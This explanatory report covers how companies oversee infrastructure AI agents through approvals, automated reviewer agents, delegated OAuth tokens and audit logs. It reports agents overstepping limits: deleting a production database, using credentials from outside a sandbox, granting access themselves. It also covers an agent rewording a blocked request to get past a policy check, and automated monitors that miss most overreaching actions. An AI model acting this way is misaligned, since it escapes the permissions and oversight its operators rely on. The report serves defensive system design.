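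The best argument for approval is that some damage happens too fast for a supervisor to stop. The PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds. Approval also makes a named person responsible for a change before it happens, and it forces the agent to state exactly what it plans to do. Even Anthropic, which argues for fewer approval prompts, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

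Supporters of supervision argue that people have limited attention and that routine approvals waste it. They can cite Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced people move from approving steps to monitoring them, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

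This is weaker evidence for infrastructure than it first appears. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users in general most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so many interruptions probably had little to do with preventing harm. Nearly all the sessions also involved writing software, which people can test before release, whereas a change to a live network affects its users before anyone sees the result.

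TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, by an executive at the network company Extreme Networks, argues for supervision in operations. It describes an agent that repairs a faulty network policy at 2 a.m. within set limits, and an engineer who checks the changes and the evidence in the morning. It also describes how this can fail when a second agent makes the same repair along with three broader changes that its limits did not flag, and the engineer sees a stable network and moves on.

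Much of the disagreement comes down to time. Supervision can prevent lasting harm if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

where the terms are the time needed to notice a problem, the time needed to stop or reverse the change, and the time before the damage becomes permanent. An immediate database deletion fails this test. With the 48-hour delay that Railway later added, the same deletion can pass it, provided that somebody gets an alert. A staged rollout helps in the same way. A firewall change that exposes customer data fails even if the old rule is easy to restore, because nobody can take back data that a stranger has copied.

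Teams can reduce the number of approvals they need by delaying when changes become permanent. A few actions are unsafe however long the delay, and people should approve those in advance. Teams need automatic alerts to supervise the rest, because a person watching a screen for rare faults will tire just as a person approving prompts does.

As a compromise, a person can approve an agent's whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes a mode in which the user edits and approves the plan before the agent starts, and can still interrupt later. People seem to take this one decision more seriously than dozens of small ones. But the agent writes its plan before it knows everything it will find. The agent in the DataTalks.Club case changed its method halfway through, so any step outside the approved plan should need a new approval.

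### Can other agents do the reviewing?

At a large enough scale, people cannot approve most actions. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran. Across more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards, and people received about 50 high-priority cases a week. These figures show that automatic review can work at this scale, but they don't measure how many harmful actions it missed.

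In Anthropic's experiment with the testers, the automatic reviewer, a second model that judges each action separately from the agent, did far better than people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. People blocked only six commands that it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked to just 943. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

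The results are much worse when the danger is less obvious. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of the same kind of reviewer by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They used 128 scenarios based on four operations tasks, including restarting services and cancelling jobs. The scenarios varied in how precise the request was, how much it could affect and how risky the environment was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions, and the researchers checked whether each went beyond what the user had authorised.

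The reviewer missed 81% of the actions that went too far and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones, according to BestHub. Some of the misses occurred because it did not examine edits to files inside the project, but it also missed 70% of the excessive actions it did examine. Anthropic has since improved the reviewer, so current versions may do better. But vague requests such as "clean up the old servers" are common in operations, and a reviewer that detects obviously destructive commands may fail to identify which servers the engineer meant.

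Using several reviewers is another option. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by multiple agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they make the same errors, the second reviewer won't catch anything the first missed. Agents built on the same model and reading the same evidence are likely to make mostly the same errors.

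The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also describe risks of using several agents. If one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can also affect the one that trusts it. When several agents contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, it can be hard to tell which one caused an error.

The Five Eyes advice is therefore safer if one reviewing agent is named as responsible for the decision and doesn't see the proposing agent's arguments or the other reviewers' votes. That agent should see the exact change, the user's request and the evidence. A team can test the agent by slipping known bad proposals into its queue, and can test human reviewers the same way.

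Letting a reviewing agent block changes is also safer than letting its approval replace a person's. An agent that can only block changes cannot approve a harmful one, though it can stop a necessary one. At the 20% false-alarm rate in the operations test, it would block about 12 of the roughly 59 harmless proposals in a 60-proposal shift, and someone would have to look at each of them.

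## Can agents use the identity and permission systems that already exist?

A gate can enforce an approval only if it can verify who gave the approval and whether that person had the authority to give it. Companies already run software that checks both for their employees. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example with a password or a security key. Authorisation determines whether that person may do what they have requested. Under role-based access control, an administrator creates a role such as "checkout deployer", gives it a set of permissions and assigns engineers to it. This is much less work than setting permissions person by person, but a role tends to include every permission its holders might ever need.

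Programs can have their own accounts, as people do. A nightly backup job, for instance, signs in with its own account. An operational agent doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because it is a program that often works for a particular person, and that person may differ from one request to the next.

### Three ways to give an agent access

| Arrangement | What the agent may do | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
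| It borrows a person's credentials | Everything that person may do | Whether the person or the agent acted |
| It has its own account | Everything the account may do, whoever is asking | Who asked |
| It has its own identity plus delegated authority | Only what both the agent and the named person may do | Whether the person wanted this particular action |

Borrowing an engineer's logins is the quickest option to set up. The engineer starts an agent on a laptop, and the agent uses whatever logins are already there. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, says that credential sharing is common and that it destroys accountability. In an interview for Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowing altogether. In the most expensive agent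 incident he had seen that year, agents using one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours.

A separate account suits an agent that does a job for the whole business. Thakker gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets, which can read the queue but change only labels and routing. This becomes risky when many people can instruct the agent, because each of them can then use its permissions.

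Infrastructure agents usually do a task for a particular engineer, so Thakker recommends delegated authority, in which every request carries both the agent's identity and the engineer's. He also recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it.

### Delegation step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard that gives a program limited access to a service without giving it the user's password. Instead, the program presents a token, a small record that is usually signed, with its requests. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. It distinguishes between impersonation, where the receiving system cannot tell the program from the person, and delegation, where the program keeps its own identity and visibly acts for the person.

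Suppose that Maya, the on-call engineer in the checkout incident, asks the agent at 14:06 to find out why payments are failing.

1. Maya signs in and receives a token that identifies her. It can include an entry called `may_act`, which names the agent as someone who may act for her.
2. The agent signs in as itself and receives its own token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. It also names the system it wants to use and the permissions it wants, known as the scope.
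4. The server checks both tokens against the company's policy. If the policy allows the delegation, the server issues a combined token.
5. The agent presents the combined token to the log system. The log system checks that the token is genuine, was issued for this system, has not expired and covers the request. It then applies its rules for Maya and for the agent.

| Entry | Maya's token | Agent's token | Combined token |
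|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maya | Agent | Maya |
| Current actor | None | None | Agent |
| Who may act for the subject | Agent | None | None |
| Intended recipient | Authorisation server | Authorisation server | Log system |
| Scope | Read logs, deploy | None | Read logs |
| Expires | 15:06 | 15:06 | 14:21 |

A company can use this standard and still fail to distinguish Maya from her agent. If the agent sends only Maya's token, the result is impersonation, because delegation also requires a token for the agent. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the company's policy determines whether the new token names both Maya and the agent. How far the scope is narrowed also depends on that policy.

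The exchange does not link the new token to the old ones either. If the company disables Maya's account at 14:10, the combined token may keep working until 14:21 unless someone has built a way to revoke it. Jones and colleagues leave revocation to each implementation, which is a good reason to keep combined tokens short-lived.

### Who may do what at 14:06 and at 14:22

While it diagnoses the fault, the agent needs to read evidence and submit a proposal. It doesn't need Maya's permission to deploy and never receives it. A separate program, the executor, applies the change.

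| Holder | Permission | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, acting for Maya | Read the checkout service's metrics, logs, request traces and deployment records; submit a proposal | 15 minutes, renewable while the incident is open |
| Executor, acting for the engineer who approved | Move the checkout service to the approved version | Five minutes |
| Rollout monitor | Return traffic to the previous version | Until the observation period ends |

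The executor's five-minute token should be issued after the gate makes its final check, not when the engineer approves. In the earlier example, seven minutes passed between the approval and the gate's check at 14:22. A five-minute token issued at approval would have expired by then, and a longer-lived one would have let the executor change the checkout service before the check. If the token is issued only after the check, the executor never receives one in this example, because the gate denies the rollback.

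A five-minute token is also long enough for the staged rollout, since the executor last moves traffic after four minutes. Most of the observation period comes after the executor's token has expired, so the monitor needs its own permission to send traffic back.

Ordinary roles are often too coarse to limit an agent to one specific action. An agent with a "checkout deployer" role, for example, may be able to deploy any version, including one with a known security hole. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more specific permissions, such as one action on one resource. If the deployment system does not support the extension, the gate has to compare the version numbers itself.

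### Short-lived credentials

Many agents still use fixed keys. NIST notes that these keys often give broad access to a service, work for anyone who has a copy, and end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent may find them there. In Anthropic's November 2026 tests, its Claude Mythos 5.2 model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.

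A short token lifetime limits the damage from a leak. If a token leaks at a random moment in its life, a thief can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is two and a half minutes for a five-minute token and 45 days for a 90-day key. A short lifetime would probably have helped at PocketOS, but it does very little once an agent holds a valid token with too much power. The deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds, so tokens also need a narrow scope.

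Thakker warns that an agent with short-lived access tokens effectively holds a long-lived secret if its environment also contains a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens. He recommends tying each token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy will not work elsewhere. NIST recommends similar protection through Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an OAuth extension that makes a program prove it holds a matching cryptographic key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

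A company can also keep credentials away from the agent completely. The agent sends its request to a proxy, a program in between, which adds the credential and passes the request on. Thakker has several warnings about this design too:

- A proxy that adds credentials to any request will also add them to a harmful one.
- A single shared credential behind the proxy makes every agent look the same in the logs.
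- A password vault on the agent's own machine has only moved the secret, not protected it.

### The OpenShift example

Red Hat has built a tool server for OpenShift that relies on permissions its customers already manage when agents use it. OpenShift is the company's platform for running applications on Kubernetes, widely used software that manages groups of machines called clusters. The server, introduced as a technology preview for early testing, uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

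An agent's request must pass several restrictions. By default, the server offers only tools that read data. An administrator must switch on the tools that make changes, and can disable destructive ones. The server also enforces the roles already defined in Kubernetes, so an agent whose account may only view the checkout service cannot restart it, even if the restart tool is switched on. A setting called `denied_resources` blocks whole classes of data, such as the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords. This setting is useful because Kubernetes roles can only add permissions, so administrators cannot use them to write exceptions such as "everything except passwords".

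For companies with many clusters, the server supports token exchange through Keycloak, an identity server. Red Hat contrasts this with handing out fixed credential files for each cluster, and says agents can work across clusters without impersonating users. The server also labels its requests so that anyone reading the logs can tell them from a person's.

An agent can bypass the server if it also has a command shell and finds a cluster credential. The read-only default and the blocked resources then no longer apply, and only the Kubernetes roles attached to that credential restrict the agent. Railway had the same problem when its dashboard delayed deletions but its API did not. An administrator should therefore put the important limits in the Kubernetes roles and treat the server's settings as an extra layer. Red Hat's published evaluation tested whether agents could find and use the tools,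 but not whether the restrictions withstand an agent that tries to get around them.

### The confused deputy

In a confused deputy attack, someone with few permissions gets a more powerful program to act for them. Suppose Tom in customer support is allowed to view the checkout error rate but not to roll back the service, and the agent is allowed to do both. Tom asks the agent to put checkout back to how it was that morning. If the deployment system checks only the agent's account, the request succeeds, and Tom has made a change he isn't allowed to make, perhaps without meaning any harm.

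The remedy is to give the agent only the permissions that it shares with the person it is working for, narrowed again to the task:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}},$$

where each $P$ is a set of permissions and $\cap$ keeps only what appears in every set. Before any narrowing by task, the result for Tom and Maya would be:

| Permission | Tom | Maya | Agent | Agent for Tom | Agent for Maya |
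|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View the error rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request a rollback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete the orders database | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Tom can't use the agent to roll back, because he doesn't have permission to do that himself. Maya is allowed to delete the database, but the agent can't do it on her behalf because its own permissions don't include deletion. If the agent had borrowed Maya's login, it could have deleted the database.

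An agent can cause this problem without an attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant whose job was to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request. With a shared administrator account, such a grant would look legitimate in the records, and nobody could later tell who had wanted it. The article proposes an approval like the single-use one for the checkout rollback, with a record that also names the agent and the user. That record would not prove that a person had approved the request if the agent could press the approval button itself, so for riskier requests the article recommends requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a physical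 key.

The intersection rule assumes that somebody made a request, but an alert can start an agent without a user. Anyone who can set off the alert is then, in effect, using the agent, even if they have far fewer permissions than it does. The attackers in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments exploited this weakness. An agent that can be started by an alert should have very few permissions of its own, and any further authority should come from a named team's standing rule.

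The rule also doesn't help when the person is authorized to take the harmful action. If Maya asks for a diagnosis and a planted log entry leads the agent to propose rolling back to a vulnerable version, both she and the agent have permission to request that rollback. Identity checks can't detect the mistake, so the evidence rules and the gate have to catch it.

Some companies may find the rule too strict. They might want Tom to restart one stuck server through the agent because that is safer than giving him a command line. The better solution is to give Tom explicit permission to request that restart, so that the company decides what he may do rather than leaving it to depend on what the agent can do.

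### Do agents need something new?

NIST argues in its August post that agents mostly make old access problems worse, because they work faster and try more routes to a goal, and that companies should start with the standards they already have. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) take the same approach in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft describes how to apply or extend existing standards and defines no new protocols.

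Others argue that these standards rest on assumptions that don't hold for agents. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that older methods worked well for people and simpler programs, but that systems of many agents require a fundamental rethink. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, tried to extend its list of identity risks to agents but decided to write a separate one. Agents can last for seconds or indefinitely, people can copy them in large numbers, and an agent's abilities can grow while its permissions stay the same. A separate list is reasonable, but it doesn't show that existing protocols can't handle those risks. Companies already issue short-lived identities to large numbers of ordinary programs, using standards such as SPIFFE, which gives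 each running program a cryptographic identity.

Much of the dispute is about agents' unpredictability. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the concept paper that began NIST's project, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. 1Password, which sells credential management, gives the example of a deployment agent that starts with access to a test environment and may need production access once the tests pass. A policy fixed in advance would either grant production access too early or deny it when the agent needs it.

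That is a good argument against fixed roles, but a weaker one against token exchange, which can issue a new permission when the tests pass. It is even weaker if a separate executor does the deployment, because the agent then never needs production access. In most infrastructure work, the investigation is the unpredictable part, so a team can give the agent fairly broad read access, except to secrets and customer data, and keep the list of changes it can make short.

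A reader commenting on NIST's post objects that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. This is true, as it is for employees, so gates and approvals are needed in addition to permissions under any identity system.

Sub-agents are harder for the existing standards to handle. Suppose Maya's agent may only read, but it passes part of its task to a second agent that may also deploy. Token exchange can record the whole chain by nesting the earlier agent inside the entry for the current one. But under Jones and colleagues' rules, the target system must base its decision only on the token's main entries and the current actor. It would therefore consider only Maya and the second agent, both of whom may deploy, and would not apply the first agent's read-only limit.

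The authorisation server can prevent this by refusing to issue a token with wider permissions than the one it replaces, but a company has to write that policy itself. NIST mentions a proposed specification, Transaction Tokens, that would carry the original context along the chain and help ensure that authority shrinks at each step. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications don't define one consistent way to represent delegation relationships across different kinds of token, so two products that both support delegation could still identify different parties as the actor.

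The case for new methods is strongest where agents create other agents or cross company boundaries. Existing standards cover most of what a company needs when its agents work on its own infrastructure, with one authorisation server and a separate executor. The larger problem may be that few companies have implemented these standards well enough. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members maintain one of the main sign-in standards, told NIST that agents depend on detailed answers from identity systems whose use and deployment are still maturing.

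Nearly everyone in the dispute has a commercial interest in the outcome. Kasselman and colleagues work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, and several of those companies sell identity products that use the existing standards. Hushmesh argued in the comments on NIST's post that agents need a new cryptographic foundation, and said it had been working on one for several years. None of these sources compares how often agents cause harm under the two approaches.

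### Where the standards stand

NIST's concept paper, published in February 2026, drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, described the community as divided, with more people wanting to evolve the standards than replace them.

On 27 October NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it; its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable; and its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try. The tenets have to work together, because stopping a confused deputy (a program tricked into misusing its authority) takes delegation, least privilege, separate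 policy, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, which supports part of the reformers' case.

The tenets are a blueprint and not a tested design. NIST plans laboratory demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practice guide. In mid-November NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, still listed the project as seeking comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

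The IETF's work on agents is also at an early stage. Its working group on workload identity, which deals with how programs identify themselves to each other, has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, and by September 2026 a working-group version had replaced the original. The group has agreed to develop the document, but the text can still change a great deal. McGuinness's proposal was an individual draft when it appeared in April. Token exchange itself is better established, because it has IETF consensus and products such as Red Hat's already use it.

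## What must the audit trail show, and are existing logs enough?

A token that names both Maya and her agent helps a later investigator only if some system records it. The audit trail is the protected record of who requested, approved and carried out each change, and what the result was. Most companies already record much of this information, but in separate systems that predate agents.

### What existing logs record

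| Record | What it usually holds |
|---|---|
| Cloud activity log | The account that called the provider's API, the operation, the resource and the time |
| Kubernetes audit log | The same details for a cluster, and optionally the content of requests and replies |
| Repository history | Who edited which lines, who reviewed the edit and who merged it |
| Change ticket | Who requested the change and why, who approved it, and when the work finished |

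How much these logs record depends on their settings. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a list of rules called an audit policy sets how much the log keeps about each request. The Metadata level records the user, time, resource and operation. The Request level adds what the user sent, and a further level adds the reply. The first matching rule applies, so a broad rule at the top of the list can override a more detailed one below it. A cluster that a company runs itself has no audit log until an administrator sets one up.

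Even a log of the full request shows only what a program submitted, which may differ from what the cluster stored. KubeDojo's training page *Kubernetes Audit Logging* explains that Kubernetes records the request before it fills in default values and applies its own checks. Recording the actual result requires querying the live system after the change.

### What they leave out when an agent acts

Suppose Maya's manager asks the next morning why the shop went back to version 41. The deployment log shows the change and the ticket shows an approval. Neither shows which measurements the agent relied on, which model it ran on or what instructions it had that day. The cloud log may name only a program's account, not Maya. The only link between the approval and the change is that they happened a few minutes apart.

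Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that an audit has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it followed policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. Checking a policy $\pi$ against a record $\mathcal{L}$ then has three possible results:

$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) \in \{\text{comply}, \text{violate}, \bot\},$$

where $\bot$ means that the record cannot settle the question. One missing field is enough to cause this. If the policy forbids a rollback unless somebody has checked the database format within the past 15 minutes, and no log has a field for the time of that check, then nobody can tell whether any rollback complied, however many events the company logged.

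The audit trail must also show failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log holds only the approved email, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary message from a successful attempt to get around the policy. *Agent Flight Recorder* similarly treats the sequence of steps, rather than the single action, as the unit of harm.

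### One complete record

The table shows a full record of the checkout incident, changed so that nobody deploys version 43. The rollback the agent proposed at 14:10 therefore passes the gate at 14:22. Sam is the engineer who approved it.

| Field | Entry | In an ordinary log? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | change-8841 | No |
| Request | "Find out why payments are failing", 14:06 | Partly: only if Maya opened a ticket |
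| Acting for | Maya | Partly: only if the log keeps both names in the token |
| Agent | checkout-agent | Yes: cloud log, if the agent has its own account |
| Model | Exact version and settings | No |
| Instructions and tools | Version 17, with a hash | Partly: the repository has the text, but not which version was running |
| Evidence accepted | Version 42 live since 14:02; failures up from 0.2% to 6%; database format unchanged, checked at 14:09; pointers to the evidence trace | No |
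| Evidence rejected | Deployment record from 13:46, too old | No |
| Proposal | Replace version 42 with version 41, 14:10 | Yes: ticket or pull request |
| Approval | Sam, 14:15, expires 14:25 | Yes: ticket, though often without an expiry time |
| What Sam saw | Saved copy of the approval screen, with a hash | No |
| Final gate check | 14:22, policy version 12: version 42 still live, approval valid, change allowed | No |
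| Execution | Executor sets the version to 41 on the basis of Sam's approval, 14:22 | Yes: cloud or Kubernetes log |
| Rollout | 5% of traffic at 14:22, 25% at 14:23, 100% at 14:26 | Yes: deployment log |
| Result | 0.2% of requests failing at 14:56, no unreadable orders | Yes: metrics and ticket |

Ordinary logs fully record six of the 15 fields, partly record three and omit six. They cover the change itself fairly well, but most of the missing fields concern how the agent and Sam reached their decisions.

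In the original version of the incident, a colleague deployed version 43 at 14:20 and the gate denied the rollback, so the record would end at the gate check. The cloud and Kubernetes logs would contain nothing about the rollback because no request reached either system. Teams should keep records of these refusals, which are evidence that the gate works and may reveal an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden change.

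### Joining the logs

The shared identifier links these separate entries into one record. The program that receives proposals should create the identifier, because an agent might copy it wrongly or reuse an old one. That program then adds it to the ticket, the approval and the executor's token, and the executor includes it in its request to the deployment system.

Each log also has to keep the identifier. If the executor puts it only in the body of a Kubernetes request, a log at the Metadata level will omit it. Matching entries by time instead is unreliable during an incident, when several people may be changing the same service within minutes of each other.

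Once the logs share an identifier, a simple program can find approved proposals with no matching execution, which may be stuck in a queue. It can also find executions with no matching approval. These bypassed the approval gate, and someone should find out how.

### Should agents use the existing audit paths?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend managing agents within a company's existing security framework instead of treating agent security as a separate discipline. Keeping agents' logs with the company's other logs lets investigators search one place, with one clock and one set of names. The company has already decided how long to keep those records and who may read them, and its auditors already know how to test them. Using the existing framework also avoids giving agents a less closely monitored route to the same systems, a gap like the one between Railway's dashboard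 and its API.

The first objection is volume. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs are often long, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful signals hard to find. An agent that makes 60 proposals in a shift would produce about 4,000 log entries if each proposal took the 68 steps per run that *Incident-Arena* reports. Kubernetes also uses more memory when it logs more, because it stores some context for every request. A team can log changes in full and reads at the Metadata level, and keep the bulky evidence trace in cheaper storage with a pointer from the main record. It should not stop logging reads entirely, because the first sign of trouble at PocketOS was an agent reading files unrelated to its task.

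More seriously, harmful actions can look normal. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. Every log entry shows a trusted identity using permissions it has, so the company takes longer to notice. The shared identifier would help because those payments would have no matching request from a person. It would not help if the attacker planted a false diagnosis and the agent then made a proper proposal that an engineer approved. Only the evidence field could then show that the diagnosis came from text a stranger wrote.

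Existing logs also depend on an investigator being able to repeat what a program did, which doesn't hold for agents. A script given the same input usually does the same thing, but the Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent may act differently even when the prompts look identical. Once the supplier has retired the model, nobody can rerun it at all. Recording which model was in use helps a little, though it doesn't make a retired model available again. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a ledger of fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring events that could supply this record.

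The gate's decision is easier to reproduce than the agent's. If the company keeps the proposed action, the evidence, the policy, the invariants, the gate program and the time of the check, an auditor can run the gate again years later and should get the same result. This would show whether the change should have passed, but not why the agent proposed it. Auditors have always judged people's decisions from records, and those decisions are no more repeatable than an agent's. A second model's decisions would be as hard to reproduce as the agent's, which is another reason not to make it the only gate.

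These objections are strong against relying on existing logs alone. They are much weaker against using those logs and adding the missing fields.

### Can anyone check the agent's own log?

Most of the missing fields would come from the harness, the software that runs the agent's tools and passes messages to and from the model. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI models read the source code of 16 agent frameworks. They found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

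Logs can also have gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls, though each looked complete.

A hash chain is a common way to protect logs. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues made a harness with such a chain write false records, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because it can only reveal changes made after the harness writes a record.

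Careful readers also missed many altered records. When the team changed one detail in each of 115 records, the most reliable of three AI readers flagged 49% of the altered copies, and a panel of people flagged 37%.

A second record, written by separate software, worked much better. The team placed one logging program between the harness and the model, and another where the harness started processes and changed files. They then checked this second record and the harness's own record against each other. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Both places have to be logged. When a modified harness recorded a failed test as a pass and also reported a pass to the model, the model traffic matched the false record, and only the log of processes showed that the test had failed.

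The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the exact rates may not carry over to infrastructure, but the principle probably does. Cloud and Kubernetes logs can already serve as a second record of changes because the agent's software does not write them. They would reveal a deployment that the agent failed to mention, or one it reported but never made. They would not reveal a missing message from the model. Detecting that requires a logging program on the connection to the model. Dai and colleagues also retrieved the model supplier's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. This check guards against a company rewriting its own ledger.

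### Protecting the record

Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection for a record. The weakest is an ordinary database table, which an administrator can edit without leaving a trace. Next come logs that only accept new entries, then hash chains, and finally digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the record without relying on the original system. Stronger protection need not add much delay. One system they describe checks each tool call against policy and signs the record, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. But *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems it reviewed. Without it, anyone relying on a trace has to trust whoever holds it.

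Signatures cannot restore a deleted log, so access to the logs must be limited too. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs. The gate, the executor and the cloud platform should write the entries, and the agent should at most submit information to them. The logs should also be kept in a separate account with different administrators. At DataTalks.Club, one Terraform command deleted the database and its automatic backups, and it could have deleted the logs too if the same state file had listed their storage.

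The agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has write access to the whole file system.

Companies have good reasons to delete logs, such as storage costs and privacy rules. Deletions on a fixed schedule don't need individual approval, but any change to the schedule does. An agent that shortens the retention period from a year to a day deletes nearly a year of logs without sending a deletion request. Turning logging off or reducing its level of detail should require the same approval.

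### What an auditor asks

Many technology companies show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The current version is the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023). Its criterion for changes, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, design, document, test, approve and implement changes to infrastructure, data and software.

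An auditor usually picks a sample of changes and asks for proof of each step. The audit firm Sensiba says companies manage approvals and testing with change tickets. *SOC 2 Change Request and Approval Process Process*, a template from the software vendor Creately, lists as evidence the requester, the approver's name and the time of approval, the linked code change and a closing note. The checkout record contains all of these and also identifies who was behind the automated account, which is a more pressing question when agents are involved. Scalr, which sells software for managing Terraform, warns that a log attributing 50 changes to "automation" is useless to an auditor.

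The auditor also wants to know whether one person could have made the change alone. Sensiba's *Independent Code Review* says separation of duties ensures that at least two people take part in every code change. Companies can enforce this by requiring peer review, requiring approval of releases, or denying developers access to production. Sensiba also lists automatic alerts about changes, which detect a problem after the change is made instead of preventing it.

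The audit firms differ on how binding this rule is. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes the points of focus the AICPA added in 2022 as new control requirements, and says nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. AAFCPAs (2023) says they are considerations, not criteria. On that reading, a company can meet CC8.1 in another way if it persuades its auditor that the control works.

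Auditors also check whether the control can be bypassed. *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, published by the IT auditors' association ISACA, recommends repository settings that block unreviewed changes to the main branch, and says that a common flaw is letting engineers change those settings at will. The US government's purchasing and property agency also limits who may merge code into protected branches (GSA, 2022). With agents, the same flaw can appear in the gate's policy, the agent's instructions and its list of tools, so changes to any of these need the same review as changes to production.

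### Can an agent be the second person?

If Maya asks the agent for a rollback and then approves the agent's proposal, the log shows two identities. But Maya could have told the agent exactly what to propose, so one person controlled the whole change. This is why Sam approves the rollback in the example. A standing rule can satisfy the same principle without waking Sam if two people approved the rule and the gate enforces it. The auditor can then examine the rule's approval and a sample of the changes made under it.

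The harder case is a reviewing agent that replaces Sam. CC8.1 does not mention people or say how many must be involved. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, by a software team whose output had nearly doubled with AI, interprets it as requiring human review, or at least controls proving that no person can release risky changes alone. An agent may also review better than a person, as the automatic reviewer did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

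Besides catching mistakes, separating duties reduces fraud because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, according to the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*. A reviewing agent cannot be bribed, but an employee who can edit its instructions or choose its evidence can commit fraud alone. KPMG adds that a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent built on it. A reviewing agent is therefore a credible second check only if the author of a change, human or AI, cannot influence it, and if it does not share an AI author's model. Even then, the agent bears no responsibility, so the record should name the person who answers for its decisions.

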